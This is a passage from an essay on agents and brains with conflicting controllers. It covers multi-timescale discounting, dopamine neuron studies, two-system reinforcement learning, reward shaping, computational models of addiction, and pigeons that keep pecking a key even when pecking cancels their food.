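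Samiei and colleagues' own agent uses several discount factors more directly. A small network called a gate sets how much weight each value function receives in each state, and the agent acts on the weighted average. The gate learns to make that average match the total undiscounted reward. A value function with a short horizon gets weight when it helps predict that total, much as a short horizon can protect a planner from a poor model.

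The researchers gave this agent three grid tasks in succession: collecting scattered items, reaching a goal while avoiding lava, and reaching a jackpot before it expired and then collecting smaller rewards. After adapting to each task, it earned 36 to 40 of a possible 40 points per episode. In the third task it found the jackpot in every run, although in about half the runs the gate favored discount factors that did poorly on their own. So the gate is not simply selecting the best horizon, though all the horizons still serve one target.

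### Dopamine neurons with different horizons

In 2025, two studies in *Nature* reported that dopamine neurons, long thought to carry the prediction errors of temporal-difference learning, discount future rewards at different rates. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) recorded 50 of these neurons in eight mice. Each of four odors signaled that water would arrive after a particular delay, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. The neurons responded less to odors that predicted a longer wait, but the response fell much faster with delay in some neurons than in others. Two example neurons had discount factors of 0.72 and 0.34 per second, which give water 3.75 seconds away about 29% and 2% of the weight of immediate water.

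Overall, an exponential curve fitted individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one, as Kurth-Nelson and Redish's architecture requires. Neurons' discount factors were also correlated between this task and a second one, which suggests that the discount factor is a property of the cell and not just measurement noise.

So the brain may well have the components of an agent with conflicting controllers. Whether it uses them that way depends on how the rest of the brain interprets the signals. Masset and colleagues suggest a different use, in which the difference between the values helps the agent work out when a reward will arrive. With two values, an agent can distinguish a small reward soon from a large one later, which it can't do with only one. Take the 7.29 and 1.25 that the two controllers assigned to the later reward. If an agent knows that they come from a single reward and from discount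 factors of 0.9 and 0.5, their ratio must be (0.9/0.5)ᵗ = 1.8ᵗ. The ratio is 5.832, which is 1.8³, so the reward is three steps away. Dividing 7.29 by 0.9³ gives its size, 10.

With more discount factors, the same method can recover a schedule of rewards. The set of values is a Laplace transform of the expected rewards over time, which the agent can approximately invert. Masset and colleagues applied this inversion to the mouse neurons' responses and recovered the timing of the water more accurately than when they assumed one shared discount factor. An agent with such a schedule can discount rewards however its task requires, or not at all.

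In their simulations, the values "are not used directly to produce behaviour" but are fed to a separate network that learns what to do. In an earlier version of the paper, Masset and colleagues simulated a maze with two forks, where small random rewards made it hard to learn from limited experience which branches led to the large ones. Far-sighted values were more reliable at the first fork, and short-sighted values at the second, close to a large reward. A network that received values at two discount factors made the best choice 94% of the time, compared with 83% for one discount factor. No part of that network favours early rewards for their own sake.

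The second study, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025), goes further in the same direction and lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six animals. Sousa's earlier thesis (2024) describes the learning method behind the work, which estimates the joint distribution of reward timing and size. The method distinguishes a certain reward of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10, although both have the same average. The Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where the team works, calls the result "a map of possible outcomes across time and magnitude". Such a map can be wrong or incomplete, but it doesn't specify which outcome to pursue.

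In an account from Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology, Masset uses the language of interests, saying that "some neurons primarily care about immediate outcomes", which is a natural way to describe a steep discount curve. But the mice in the odor task could not choose between sooner and later rewards or bind themselves in advance. The recordings show that the neurons' signals differ in time horizon, but not that each signal pushes the animal towards a different action.

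*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* provides better evidence for rival time horizons. In rats, dopamine signals worked on progressively shorter timescales from the ventral striatum to the dorsomedial and then the dorsolateral striatum, which a rat needs for its lever-pressing habit. If these regions influence action separately, a habit could discount the same food more steeply than a plan does. In the review *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) had considered this possibility and suggested that a patient planning system might control the decision to commit, while a less patient habit system would take over once the immediate reward was available.

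An experiment could separate the two readings by offering an animal a sooner and a later reward, with a chance to commit beforehand, and then silencing the dopamine neurons with the shortest horizons. If these neurons' values feed directly into an average, the animal should become more patient and less interested in committing. If the brain uses the values to work out when rewards will come, the animal should become worse at judging short delays, and its choices could shift in either direction. The experimenters would need to let the animal relearn the task after the silencing, because suddenly losing part of its input may bias any system for a while. If the animal were still more patient after relearning, that would be fairly strong evidence that the short-horizon neurons had been acting as a separate interest.

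## A doughnut, a kale smoothie and two reward functions

Two controllers with the same discount factor can still disagree if they assign different rewards to the same outcome. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models an agent with a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2, which can differ in their rewards, their discount factors or both. Economists usually apply such two-selves models to a single choice or a simple series of choices. The paper extends them to *Markov decision problems*, tasks with many steps where what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

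### Overruling system 1

System 1 proposes the action that is best by its own rewards. System 2 can overrule it, but this has a *control cost*, which is proportional to the reward that system 1 gives up:

worth of action a = r₂(a) − ψ · [ r₁(a*) − r₁(a) ]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two reward functions, a* is system 1's top-ranked action, and ψ sets how hard it is to overrule system 1. The agent takes the action with the highest worth.

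Suppose a dieter is choosing between a doughnut and a kale smoothie. The doughnut gives system 1 a reward of 1 and system 2 a reward of −1, because it breaks the diet. The smoothie gives system 1 a reward of 0 and system 2 a reward of 1. Eating the doughnut has no control cost, so it is worth −1. Choosing the smoothie has a control cost of ψ, so it is worth 1 − ψ. The agent therefore picks the smoothie if ψ is at most 2.

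If the agent chooses one step in advance, each system discounts its own rewards. The doughnut is worth −γ₂ and the smoothie γ₂ − ψγ₁, so the agent picks the smoothie if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁. With γ₂ = 0.99 and γ₁ = 0.6, that limit is 3.3. An agent with ψ = 3 would order the smoothie in advance, but it would take the doughnut if both were available immediately.

When the discount factors are equal, the limit is 2 at any distance and the agent never changes its choice. But resisting the doughnut still lowers the value of the smoothie. With ψ = 1, the smoothie is worth 1 on its own and 0 beside a doughnut. This is Gul and Pesendorfer's menu formula, with r₂ as u and ψ · r₁ as v.

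Ordering in advance would not avoid this loss, because system 2 has to overrule system 1 to place the order. One step before the choice, ordering the smoothie is worth γ₂ − ψγ₁, and waiting to choose it at the table is worth γ₂ − ψγ₂. The gain from ordering early is the difference, ψ(γ₂ − γ₁), which is zero if the discount factors are equal. With ψ = 1, γ₂ = 0.99 and γ₁ = 0.6, it is 0.39. So the agent is better off when the shop runs out of doughnuts even if the two systems differ only in their rewards, but it gains by binding itself only if system 1 is also less patient than system 2.

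If the two systems have the same rewards and discount factor, system 1 always proposes an action that is also best for system 2. The bracket and the control cost are then zero in every state, however large ψ is. This assumes that both systems know the true values, as they do in Peysakhovich's model. A rat might also need effort to overrule an outdated habit, so effort alone isn't evidence of different rewards.

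### A detour around the doughnut

Over a longer task, the control cost depends on what system 1 expects to happen later. Peysakhovich considers two versions. A *naive* system 1 expects to get its way from the next step onward. A *sophisticated* one correctly predicts what the whole agent will do. In the sophisticated version, the agent chooses the plan π that maximises

V₂(s, π) + ψ · V₁(s, π)

where V₁ and V₂ are the plan's values for the two systems from state s. This is a weighted version of the pooling in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's agent, but the rewards can now differ as well as the discount factors.

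If the agent has two chances to stop on the way to a doughnut and will certainly stop at the second, stopping at the first has no control cost under the sophisticated version, because system 1 was not going to get the doughnut anyway. Under the naive version, stopping at the first does have a control cost, because system 1 still expects to eat the doughnut.

Peysakhovich put both versions in a grid containing one doughnut and one smoothie, either of which ended the task. The discount factors were 0.99 and 0.6, and ψ was 5. If both snacks are n steps away, the agent prefers the smoothie when ψ is at most 2 × 1.65ⁿ. That limit is 3.3 at one step and 5.4 at two, so an agent with ψ = 5 prefers the smoothie only when both snacks are at least two steps away.

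System 2 alone would have walked to the smoothie by the shortest route, and system 1 alone would have gone to the doughnut. Starting from a corner, both versions of the combined agent detoured around the doughnut to reach the smoothie. The sophisticated version stayed just one step clear of the doughnut, while the naive version kept well away. A combined agent that started close to the doughnut ate it.

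The formula explains the wider detour. A move away from the doughnut adds two steps to the shortest route there, one out and one back. For the naive version, the control cost of that move is 5 × (0.6 − 0.6³) = 1.92 when the doughnut is one step away, but only 0.41 at four steps. Keeping its distance therefore lowers the agent's control cost. Peysakhovich finds the naive version more psychologically plausible but leaves the question to experiments.

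These routes can mislead an observer. Peysakhovich simulated 50 journeys from every starting square and gave them to a standard program for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's reward function from its behavior. The program fitted a single reward function, which favored doughnuts because the agent ate them when it started nearby. Using the correct two-system model instead showed that only system 1 liked doughnuts. But using the naive version of that model for the sophisticated agent gave the wrong result. An observer therefore needs to know how two sets of interests interact to recover them from behavior. Peysakhovich acknowledges that calling system 2's rewards the person's true goals is a further assumption.

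### A penalty that arrives too late

Peysakhovich suggests that differences in how two systems in one brain learn provide a "plausible foundation" for the differences in their rewards. A model-free system 1 would learn from a few doughnuts that they are delicious, but it would miss the penalty for breaking the diet because the penalty comes much later. A model-based system 2 can include that penalty in its plan.

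This explains why the systems would assign different values to a doughnut, but not why they would have different rewards. Suppose that a doughnut gives both systems a reward of 1 now and −3 ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, its true value is 1 − 3 × 0.99¹⁰ = −1.71. Temporal-difference learning can find this value. With a learning rate of 1 and one update per step, the stored value is still 1 after ten doughnuts and becomes −1.71 after the eleventh.

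The learner may never link Tuesday's penalty to Monday's doughnut if the states in between contain no record of the doughnut. It will instead associate the penalty with whatever came just before. This is a failure of *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which action led to which reward. The failure can last indefinitely, but it is still an error about a shared reward, and a memory of Monday's doughnut would allow the learner to correct it.

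Peysakhovich also cites evidence that experiences such as seeing one's own investments collapse affect later decisions differently from information learned secondhand. This evidence supports the idea of two ways of learning, but it doesn't show that the two have different goals.

An experimenter could move the penalty to just after the doughnut. A system that had failed to assign credit should soon learn to avoid doughnuts, while one whose reward function left out the diet would keep eating them. A system with a discount factor of 0.6 would also learn to avoid them, since it had ignored the penalty only because a penalty ten steps away gets a weight of 0.006. To distinguish this system from the one that had failed to assign credit, the experimenter could keep the original delay and turn on a light that stays on from the doughnut until the penalty. The light would help a system that couldn't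 trace the penalty to its cause, but it wouldn't increase the weight that a steep discounter gives the penalty.

The rewards may still differ in some cases. If system 1 learned only from sugar, no amount of experience would teach it to value the diet. But this would be due to the limited signals it receives, and model-free learning doesn't imply that limit.

### How large a private bonus has to be

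Two systems with equal discount factors that both assign 1 to the smoothie and −1 to the doughnut will both prefer the smoothie. Adding a private bonus, D, to system 1's reward for the doughnut raises that reward to D − 1, so system 1 prefers the doughnut only if D is greater than 2. To create a conflict, the bonus must therefore exceed the planner's margin, the amount by which the smoothie is better under system 2's rewards.

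With ψ = 1, the results are:

| Private bonus D | System 1 proposes | Control cost of the smoothie | Agent takes | Gain from removing the doughnut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Smoothie | 0 | Smoothie | 0 |
| 1.9 | Smoothie | 0 | Smoothie | 0 |
| 2.1 | Doughnut | 0.1 | Smoothie | 0.1 |
| 3 | Doughnut | 1 | Smoothie | 1 |
| 4.5 | Doughnut | 2.5 | Doughnut | 2 |

The row with D = 3 matches Peysakhovich's example, where system 1 prefers the doughnut by 1. When D is below 2, the reward functions differ but nobody gains from removing the doughnut. When D is between 2 and 4, the temptation doesn't show in the agent's choices, as in the lunch example. The agent gives in when D exceeds 2 + 2/ψ, which is 4 here.

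The threshold depends on what else is available. Suppose D is 1, the smoothies have sold out, and the alternative is crackers, which both systems value at −0.5. System 2 prefers the crackers to the doughnut by 0.5. System 1 prefers the doughnut because it values it at 0, so the bonus that was harmless when smoothies were available now creates a temptation.

As with Gul and Pesendorfer's u and v, nearly any difference leads to a conflict somewhere if there are enough options. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) shows that if an agent can choose any policy, including randomised ones, some change that improves its performance under one reward function will worsen it under another, unless one of the functions is constant or the two are equivalent. With a finite set of policies, there are always pairs of different reward functions that never conflict. The smoothie and the doughnut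 with D below 2 are a simple example.

A much smaller bonus can also change the agent's behaviour if the agent can collect it repeatedly. Suppose system 1 gets a bonus of 0.04 each time it passes a bakery, and it can walk past once every four steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling forever is worth 0.04/(1 − 0.99⁴), or about 1.02. System 1 would therefore circle the bakery and never collect the smoothie, which is worth 1. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a similar case from practice, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra rewards for progress towards its goal and ended up riding in circles.

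### Extra rewards that cancel out

Designers add extra rewards because they can speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this bonus to each move from s to s′:

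F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The bonuses cancel along any route. Entering a state s′ adds γ · Φ(s′), and leaving it one step later subtracts Φ(s′), which is discounted by one more factor of γ and so cancels the addition. If the potential is zero where the task ends, the total is −Φ of the starting state. All plans from that state therefore gain or lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

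Suppose the bakery has a potential of 3 and every other state has a potential of 0. With γ = 0.99, system 1 gets a bonus of 2.97 for walking in and loses 3 on leaving. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 2.97, and the visit adds nothing. The loss also applies if system 1 eats the doughnut, because eating it ends the task in a state with a potential of 0.

System 2 receives none of these bonuses, and 2.97 is well above its margin of 2. But if the systems are otherwise the same, they have the same best plan, so the control cost is zero and System 2 has no reason to close the bakery. This cost compares two actions from a single state, and shaping changes the value of both by the same amount.

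This works only if the bonus uses the same discount factor as the system that receives it. If system 1 discounts at 0.6 and the bonus still uses 0.99, the later loss of 3 counts as only 1.8, so the visit appears to gain 1.17, which could be enough to make system 1 choose it.

Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any other change may alter the best policy, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number. Conflict therefore depends on whether the differences in reward, added up over whole plans, exceed the planner's margin, and the size of a difference at one moment is a poor guide to it. A bonus of 0.04 can exceed the margin if no later penalty cancels it, while a bonus of 2.97 has no effect if the agent loses it again on leaving.

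### A signal that learning can't cancel

An addictive drug might seem to work like a large private bonus. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed in 2004 that it disrupts learning instead. If dopamine carries the prediction error, it should stop responding to a reward that the agent has learned to expect. But cocaine raises dopamine directly, so Redish added a term Z that learning can't remove:

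prediction error = max( γ · [ r + V(s′) ] − V(s) + Z, Z )

V(s) is the stored value of the state that leads to the drug, and r is the drug's ordinary reward. Because the error is never less than Z, every dose raises the stored value.

In his simulations, r was 1 and Z was 0.025. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, there is no discounting, and nothing of value follows the dose. With a natural reward of 1, the stored value rises to 1 and stops. With the drug, it passes 1 and keeps rising by 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.005 per dose. It reaches about 2 after 200 more doses and about 3 after another 200.

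An ordinary bonus of 0.025 would change the ranking only where the planner's margin was smaller than 0.025. Here, a surge of the same size eventually overcomes any fixed margin, because it accumulates in the stored value. No finite reward for the drug would have this effect, because ordinary learning would settle at that reward's value. The surge isn't potential-based shaping either, because no later loss offsets it.

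Redish contrasts his model with the economic theory of rational addiction, in which users maximise their own utility. In his model, the agent eventually rejects larger rewards for a less rewarding drug, a choice he calls irrational. The drug's stored value is meant to predict reward but becomes less accurate with every dose. With more experience, the controller that uses this value therefore disagrees more with a well-informed planner, even though both have the same reward function. More data won't fix the error because it comes from the learning rule, so the planner has a lasting reason to keep the drug out of reach.

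He thought it very unlikely that the values really grow without limit. In another simulation, dopamine became 1% less effective with each dose. The values stayed finite, and the agent behaved in much the same way.

*Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) reports that experiments have since supported only parts of the model. In one test, rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The 2004 model predicts that the remaining lever should still gain value, because every dose adds to it, but the results did not fit.

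Another test used *blocking*. If a light already predicts food, an animal learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the food no longer produces a prediction error. A drug that always produces a prediction error should prevent blocking. The first experiment found normal blocking with a drug. A later one, by Jaffe and colleagues, found normal blocking for food in all rats and for nicotine in most of them. But the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine learned about the second cue, as the model predicts. The model may therefore describe a vulnerable minority, although one positive result in a subgroup is limited support.

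Some rats also seem to value cocaine differently depending on how their preference is measured. They will press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin, yet they choose saccharin when both are on offer. Redish thinks the most likely explanation is that repeated pressing relies on habit and the direct choice relies on planning. The experiment doesn't show whether the habit system overestimates cocaine's value or the two systems have different rewards.

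He now regards addiction as a symptom with several possible causes. A teenager who smokes because he wrongly thinks it makes him attractive has a false belief about outcomes. Another user may know the risks but discount them steeply, and better information wouldn't change that.

### Mistakes that people plan around

Economists have also described addictive choices as errors. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) starts from the premise that addicts' drug use is often a mistake. It also assumes that experience makes people sensitive to cues that trigger such mistakes, and that addicts understand and manage this sensitivity.

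*Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002), an earlier version, gives the details. A person is in either a *cold mode*, where she considers every option and consequence, or a *hot mode*, where she always takes the drug. Her preferences are the same in both. She begins each period in the cold mode and decides whether to expose herself to cues, avoid them or enter a clinic. Cues may then put her in the hot mode, and using the drug makes this more likely in later periods.

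Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has a 40% chance of entering the hot mode at a party and a 10% chance at home. Staying at home is 0.5 units less enjoyable than the party, and the clinic, where there are no drugs, is 0.9 units less enjoyable. If a lapse makes her 3 units worse off, her expected loss is 1.2 at the party, 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 at home and 0.9 at the clinic, so she stays at home. If a lapse makes her 5 units worse off, her expected loss is 2.0 at the party, 1.0 at home and still 0.9 at the clinic, so she enters the clinic, restricting her own options even though she has only one set of preferences.

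Both theories treat addictive choices as mistakes, but of different kinds. Redish's agent compares the drug with other rewards and gets the comparison wrong. It still responds to the drug's price, though less as it gains experience. Bernheim and Rangel's person makes no comparison in the hot mode, so only her decisions in the cold mode respond to prices.

The gap between intentions and behavior is large. Bernheim and Rangel report that 70% of American smokers in 2000 wanted to quit completely and 41% tried to quit and stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7% abstained for more than three months. These figures don't show that smoking was a mistake, because a person with two sets of preferences could behave the same way.

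Bernheim and Rangel object that in theories of temptation, removing an option helps by suppressing the craving, whereas many addicts who enter a clinic expect to have cravings there and want to be unable to act on them. This objection is too strong, because in Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, someone who would have given in gains from a smaller menu simply by ending up with a better option.

Later models also cover much of the same behavior without treating it as a mistake. *Harmful addiction* (2007) defines consumption as compulsive if the person would have chosen differently had they been able to commit in advance. A good is addictive if consuming it makes later consumption more compulsive. For suitable parameters, the model predicts that a person will visit a clinic repeatedly, with drug use rising between visits. In Pennesi's model, cues arouse a "hot" self whose preferences may conflict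 with those of a "cold" self. For example, a picture of a starving child can give more influence to an altruistic self, and few people would call the resulting donation a mistake.

The best evidence for a mistake is that people sometimes change their choice when someone reminds them of consequences they already know. Bernheim and Rangel report that such reminders can temporarily stop a recovering addict from using a drug during a strong craving. In experiments by Walter Mischel and colleagues, children who could have a small prize at once or wait for a better one waited longer when the small prize was covered. Neither the reminder nor the cover provides new information about the options, so attention seems to matter separately from knowledge. But covering the prize could also weaken the desire for it, which would fit a theory of two selves equally well.

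Attention to the consequences isn't always enough, either. Bernheim and Rangel quote a description of a heroin addict who rushed out to find the drug while knowing that it was disastrous. He already had any information a reminder could have supplied. He also felt driven by an outside force, which is not how people usually describe acting on a preference.

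## A pigeon that pecks away its own food

Like the addict, a pigeon can keep doing something that works against it, and its situation is simple enough to describe with a few equations. If a small disc on the wall, called a key, lights up shortly before grain arrives, a hungry pigeon soon begins to peck the key, although the grain would come anyway. Brown and Jenkins discovered this in experiments where 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, according to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*.

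In 1969 Williams and Williams changed one rule so that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. Psychologists call this procedure *negative automaintenance*. The best response was now to leave the key alone. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that most of the pigeons kept pecking, though less than before, and lost a significant amount of food.

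The usual explanation is *Pavlovian control*, in which a cue that predicts something good or bad triggers an inborn response, such as approach or withdrawal, regardless of what the response leads to. *Instrumental control* chooses actions by their consequences. Both the planner and the model-free controller from earlier sections are instrumental.

In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Schwartz tested whether the pigeons pecked simply because they liked turning off the light, using a key that stayed lit when pecked. They still pecked on 50–66% of trials, even though pecks cancelled the food. An experiment in *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973) used one key color to signal food and another to signal a shock, and a peck prevented whichever was due. The pigeons pecked when they expected food and not when they expected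 a shock, even though they lost food and received shocks as a result.

Studies disagree about how long such pecking lasts. Sanabria and colleagues, in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006), estimated that it eventually fell close to the rate at which pigeons peck without any training. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree partly because pigeons differ. In related experiments, some rats approach the cue and others go to the place where the food will appear. A model with both types can reproduce both sets of pigeon results. But Lesaint and colleagues tuned the model by hand, and the two procedures also differed, so differences between pigeons are only a possible explanation.

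### A push toward the key

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) turned the explanation into a reinforcement-learning model. The three researchers behind the 2005 rat model wrote it with Ben Seymour. In the model, the bird either withholds (N) or pecks (G), and it learns three averages by the usual prediction-error rule: q_N, the food after withholding; q_G, the food after pecking; and v, the food per trial whatever it does.

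The instrumental controller favors each action by its *advantage*, which is how much better the action is than average. The Pavlovian controller adds a push toward pecking equal to v. A weight ω between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the push relative to the advantages:

strength of N = (1 − ω) · (q_N − v)

strength of G = (1 − ω) · (q_G − v) + ω · v

The bird chooses at random, with better odds for the stronger action:

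P(N) = σ( μ · [ (1 − ω) · (q_N − q_G) − ω · v ] ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The steepness μ sets how reliably the bird takes the stronger action. Withholding always brings food and pecking never does, so q_N settles at 1 and q_G at 0. The average v settles at the share of trials on which the bird withholds. Writing p for that share gives:

p = σ( μ · [ (1 − ω) − ω · p ] )

With μ = 5 and ω = 0.8, the solution is p ≈ 0.38. The bracket is then 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.376, or about −0.10, and σ(−0.5) is about 0.38. At ω = 2/3, the bracket is zero when p = 1/2, so the bird withholds half the time whatever the steepness. The table gives p, which is also the average food per trial, for several weights.

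| Pavlovian weight ω | Withholds, μ = 5 | Withholds, μ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The push partly limits itself, because when the bird pecks more, it gets less food, which lowers v and weakens the push. If the push at ω = 0.8 stayed as strong as it would be with food on every trial, the bird would withhold only about 5% of the time.

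All of the bird's estimates are correct. Withholding brings 1, pecking brings 0, and the average trial brings 0.38. Yet the bird would get food on every trial if the experimenter covered the key to prevent pecking. The menu with only withholding is worth 1, the menu with both actions 0.38, and the menu with only pecking 0. The woman at lunch ranked her restaurants in the same order.

More precise choices reduced the noisy controller's need for a smaller menu, but they increase the pigeon's need for one when the weight is above 2/3. This is because a steeper rule makes the pigeon follow the push more closely.

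If the bird always took the stronger action, a push with a weight of up to one half would do no harm, since ω · v could not exceed 1 − ω. If its choices are somewhat random, any weight above zero makes it lose a little more food, but at ω = 0.2 and μ = 5 the increase is only about 4 percentage points.

### The same goal, with fewer ways to pursue it

Dayan and colleagues reach a conclusion close to the one from 2005. They think the Pavlovian system need not have different goals from the instrumental one. It has "a somewhat rigid and impoverished set of actions", mainly approach and withdrawal. An animal will learn to press a lever that turns on a light previously paired with food, and will approach the light once it is on. Both controllers treat the light as good, but the instrumental one produces the lever press and the Pavlovian one produces the approach.

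They therefore disagree with the economists Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, whose account of impulse Daw and colleagues had also rejected. In that account, a deliberative system has both short-term and long-term goals, an affective system has only short-term ones, and overruling the affective system takes willpower. Dayan and colleagues reply that approach behavior can look short-sighted even when the two systems have the same goals, because animals approach things they can reach.

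They illustrate this with an agent in an 8 × 12 grid that has food behind a fence and a light elsewhere. The agent has learned to associate the light with food, though the light provides none. As the Pavlovian weight rises, the agent's routes bend towards the light, and it will probably visit the light before the food if it starts within a growing region around the light. At intermediate weights, whether it goes to the light first depends on where it starts. Dogs behaved similarly in Wolfgang Köhler's experiments. Those released far from a fence ran around it to reach food on the other side, while those released close to the fence ran straight at the food and got stuck.

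I think the pigeons count against short-term goals as a general explanation, at least for this behavior. Pecking brings no grain even in the short term, so a system that cared only about the next few seconds would also leave the key alone. A dieter looking at a cream bun is harder to classify because approaching the bun does bring an early reward, so both theories predict that she will be drawn to it.

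Dayan and colleagues assumed that the two systems have the same goals, so their simulations can't settle the matter either. They also don't claim to explain all impatience. People discount hyperbolically even in purely abstract tasks, where there is nothing to approach.

### Is the push a mistaken forecast?

Dorfman and Gershman (2019) make the best case for calling the pecking an error, in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*. In their theory, the Pavlovian system predicts reward from the cue alone. The instrumental system predicts it from the cue and the action together, so it can capture more patterns but is more likely to overfit a small amount of data. The weight given to the Pavlovian system is the brain's estimate of the probability that actions make no difference to reward. A pigeon that pecks would then have accurate value estimates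 but give the Pavlovian system the wrong weight.

The theory predicts that people will rely more on the Pavlovian system when they have less control. Dorfman and Gershman tested this online by showing people colored shapes. Pressing the space bar was rewarded 75% of the time for one shape, and not pressing was rewarded equally often for another. A third shape set the level of control, with pressing rewarded half the time in the low-control condition and 80% of the time in the high-control condition. They measured the *Go bias*, which is how much more accurate people were when they had to press than when they had to hold back.

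The bias was larger under low control, both among 185 people who each did one condition and among 129 who did both. The differences were small, at 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations. Dorfman and Gershman had excluded about 30% of each original sample for inaccurate responses. The bias also shrank with practice, as expected if people were gradually learning that their actions mattered.

Whether the pigeon gets food depends entirely on what it does, so with enough trials the weight should fall to zero and the pecking should stop. The birds that nearly stopped pecking fit this prediction, but the persistent ones do not, unless they needed more trials. Dorfman and Gershman list negative automaintenance among the cases they have not yet extended their model to.

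A deeper difficulty is that prediction alone wouldn't produce the push. A system that ignores actions should predict the same reward for pecking and for withholding, which would favor neither. In Dorfman and Gershman's model, the Pavlovian system assigns the expected reward to acting and zero to holding back. That zero comes from a built-in link between expecting a reward and moving, not from data. Their theory may therefore explain how strong the push is, but it assumes that the push exists.

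### Does part of the bird want to peck?

The case for a conflict of interest is that the pigeon acts as if pecking had a reward of its own. With ω = 0.8 and μ = 5, the choice rule produces the same behavior as a rule with a steepness of 1 and a private bonus of ωv/(1 − ω), or about 1.5, for each peck. If the weight is fixed, the bonus never disappears, however much the bird learns. Even with perfect information, the two controllers would propose different actions, and the instrumental one would still gain from covering the key. Judged by the second and third test questions, the pigeon looks like the saver with two discount factors.

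Suppose the bird really enjoys pecking. It could first choose between a chamber with a key and one without, using a signal that doesn't itself trigger approach. In the chamber with the key, it would get an average of 0.38 in food per trial, plus a bonus of 1.5 on 62% of trials, for an average total of about 1.3. The other chamber would give it only food, worth 1, so it should choose the one with the key. A bird that is merely pushed to peck should choose the chamber without the key. That choice would rule out simple enjoyment, but it wouldn't rule out a second system that alone enjoys pecking and has no influence over the choice of chamber.

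Still, both controllers in the 2006 model rank food above no food, so their interests don't conflict. The push is strong only because v is high, so the Pavlovian controller is responding to the same food that its response takes away. I would therefore call this a separate kind of case, in which two controllers share a goal and have accurate estimates, but one of them can propose only one action.

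Value-free habits also rank actions rather than outcomes. But a rat can lose such a habit by repeatedly doing something else, whereas the pigeon gets food each time it withholds a peck, and that food renews its tendency to peck.

Adding an option can help the pigeon as much as removing one. Lesaint and colleagues report that pigeons unable to stop pecking would shift their pecks to a second lit key that had no effect on the food. We can add such a key to the 2006 model, with an equal push toward each key, ω = 0.8 and μ = 5. The bird still can't stop pecking, but it can learn which key to peck, so it pecks the harmless one on about 70% of trials and its average food rises from 0.38 to 0.74.

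### A lever that becomes attractive overnight

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue that Pavlovian responses can be surprisingly up to date, unlike the overtrained rat's stale value for pressing a lever. Their main evidence is an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, in which a lever appeared just before rats received a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled a different lever that predicted sugar water.

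On a later day, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state they had never been in. The salt lever then appeared without any salt. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it almost as eagerly as the sugar lever, and more than ten times as much as they had during training. They did this the first time they saw the lever in their new state, before they could learn that salt now tasted good. Their behavior toward the sugar lever didn't change.

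A stored value could not have produced this, since every past experience with the salt lever had been bad. The rats must have represented what the lever predicted and combined that with their current need. Dayan and Berridge therefore count this as model-based prediction inside the Pavlovian system. Such prediction may adapt faster than instrumental control, which in some devaluation experiments changed only after the rat had tasted the food.

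Pavlovian values don't always update so quickly. After long training, a cue can keep prompting an animal to seek food that has become worthless. Dayan and Berridge also had no full account of how the brain computes the new value, although an algorithm in the later paper *Reward Bases* reproduces the sudden change.

The salt experiment supports distinguishing the information available to a Pavlovian system from the responses it can produce. The rats' valuation of the lever was up to date, but they responded by nibbling it, even though the metal wasn't salty and pressing it had never delivered salt. Better information had changed their response from withdrawal to approach without making it any more useful.

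### Pressing for a reward that requires waiting

If reward cues trigger approach in people too, cues for *immediate* reward might trigger more of it. Burghoorn, Scheres and colleagues tested this with 184 people in *Pavlovian impatience* (2024). Each person first made a series of choices that identified how much money today they found as attractive as €28 in 120 days. The average was about €13.

They then played a game with four gems. Two required a key press and two required holding back. In each pair, a correct response could win the immediate reward for one gem and the delayed reward for the other. Players had 0.6 seconds to respond and learned by trial and error, but the feedback was misleading 20% of the time. A lottery at the end paid out some of the winnings.

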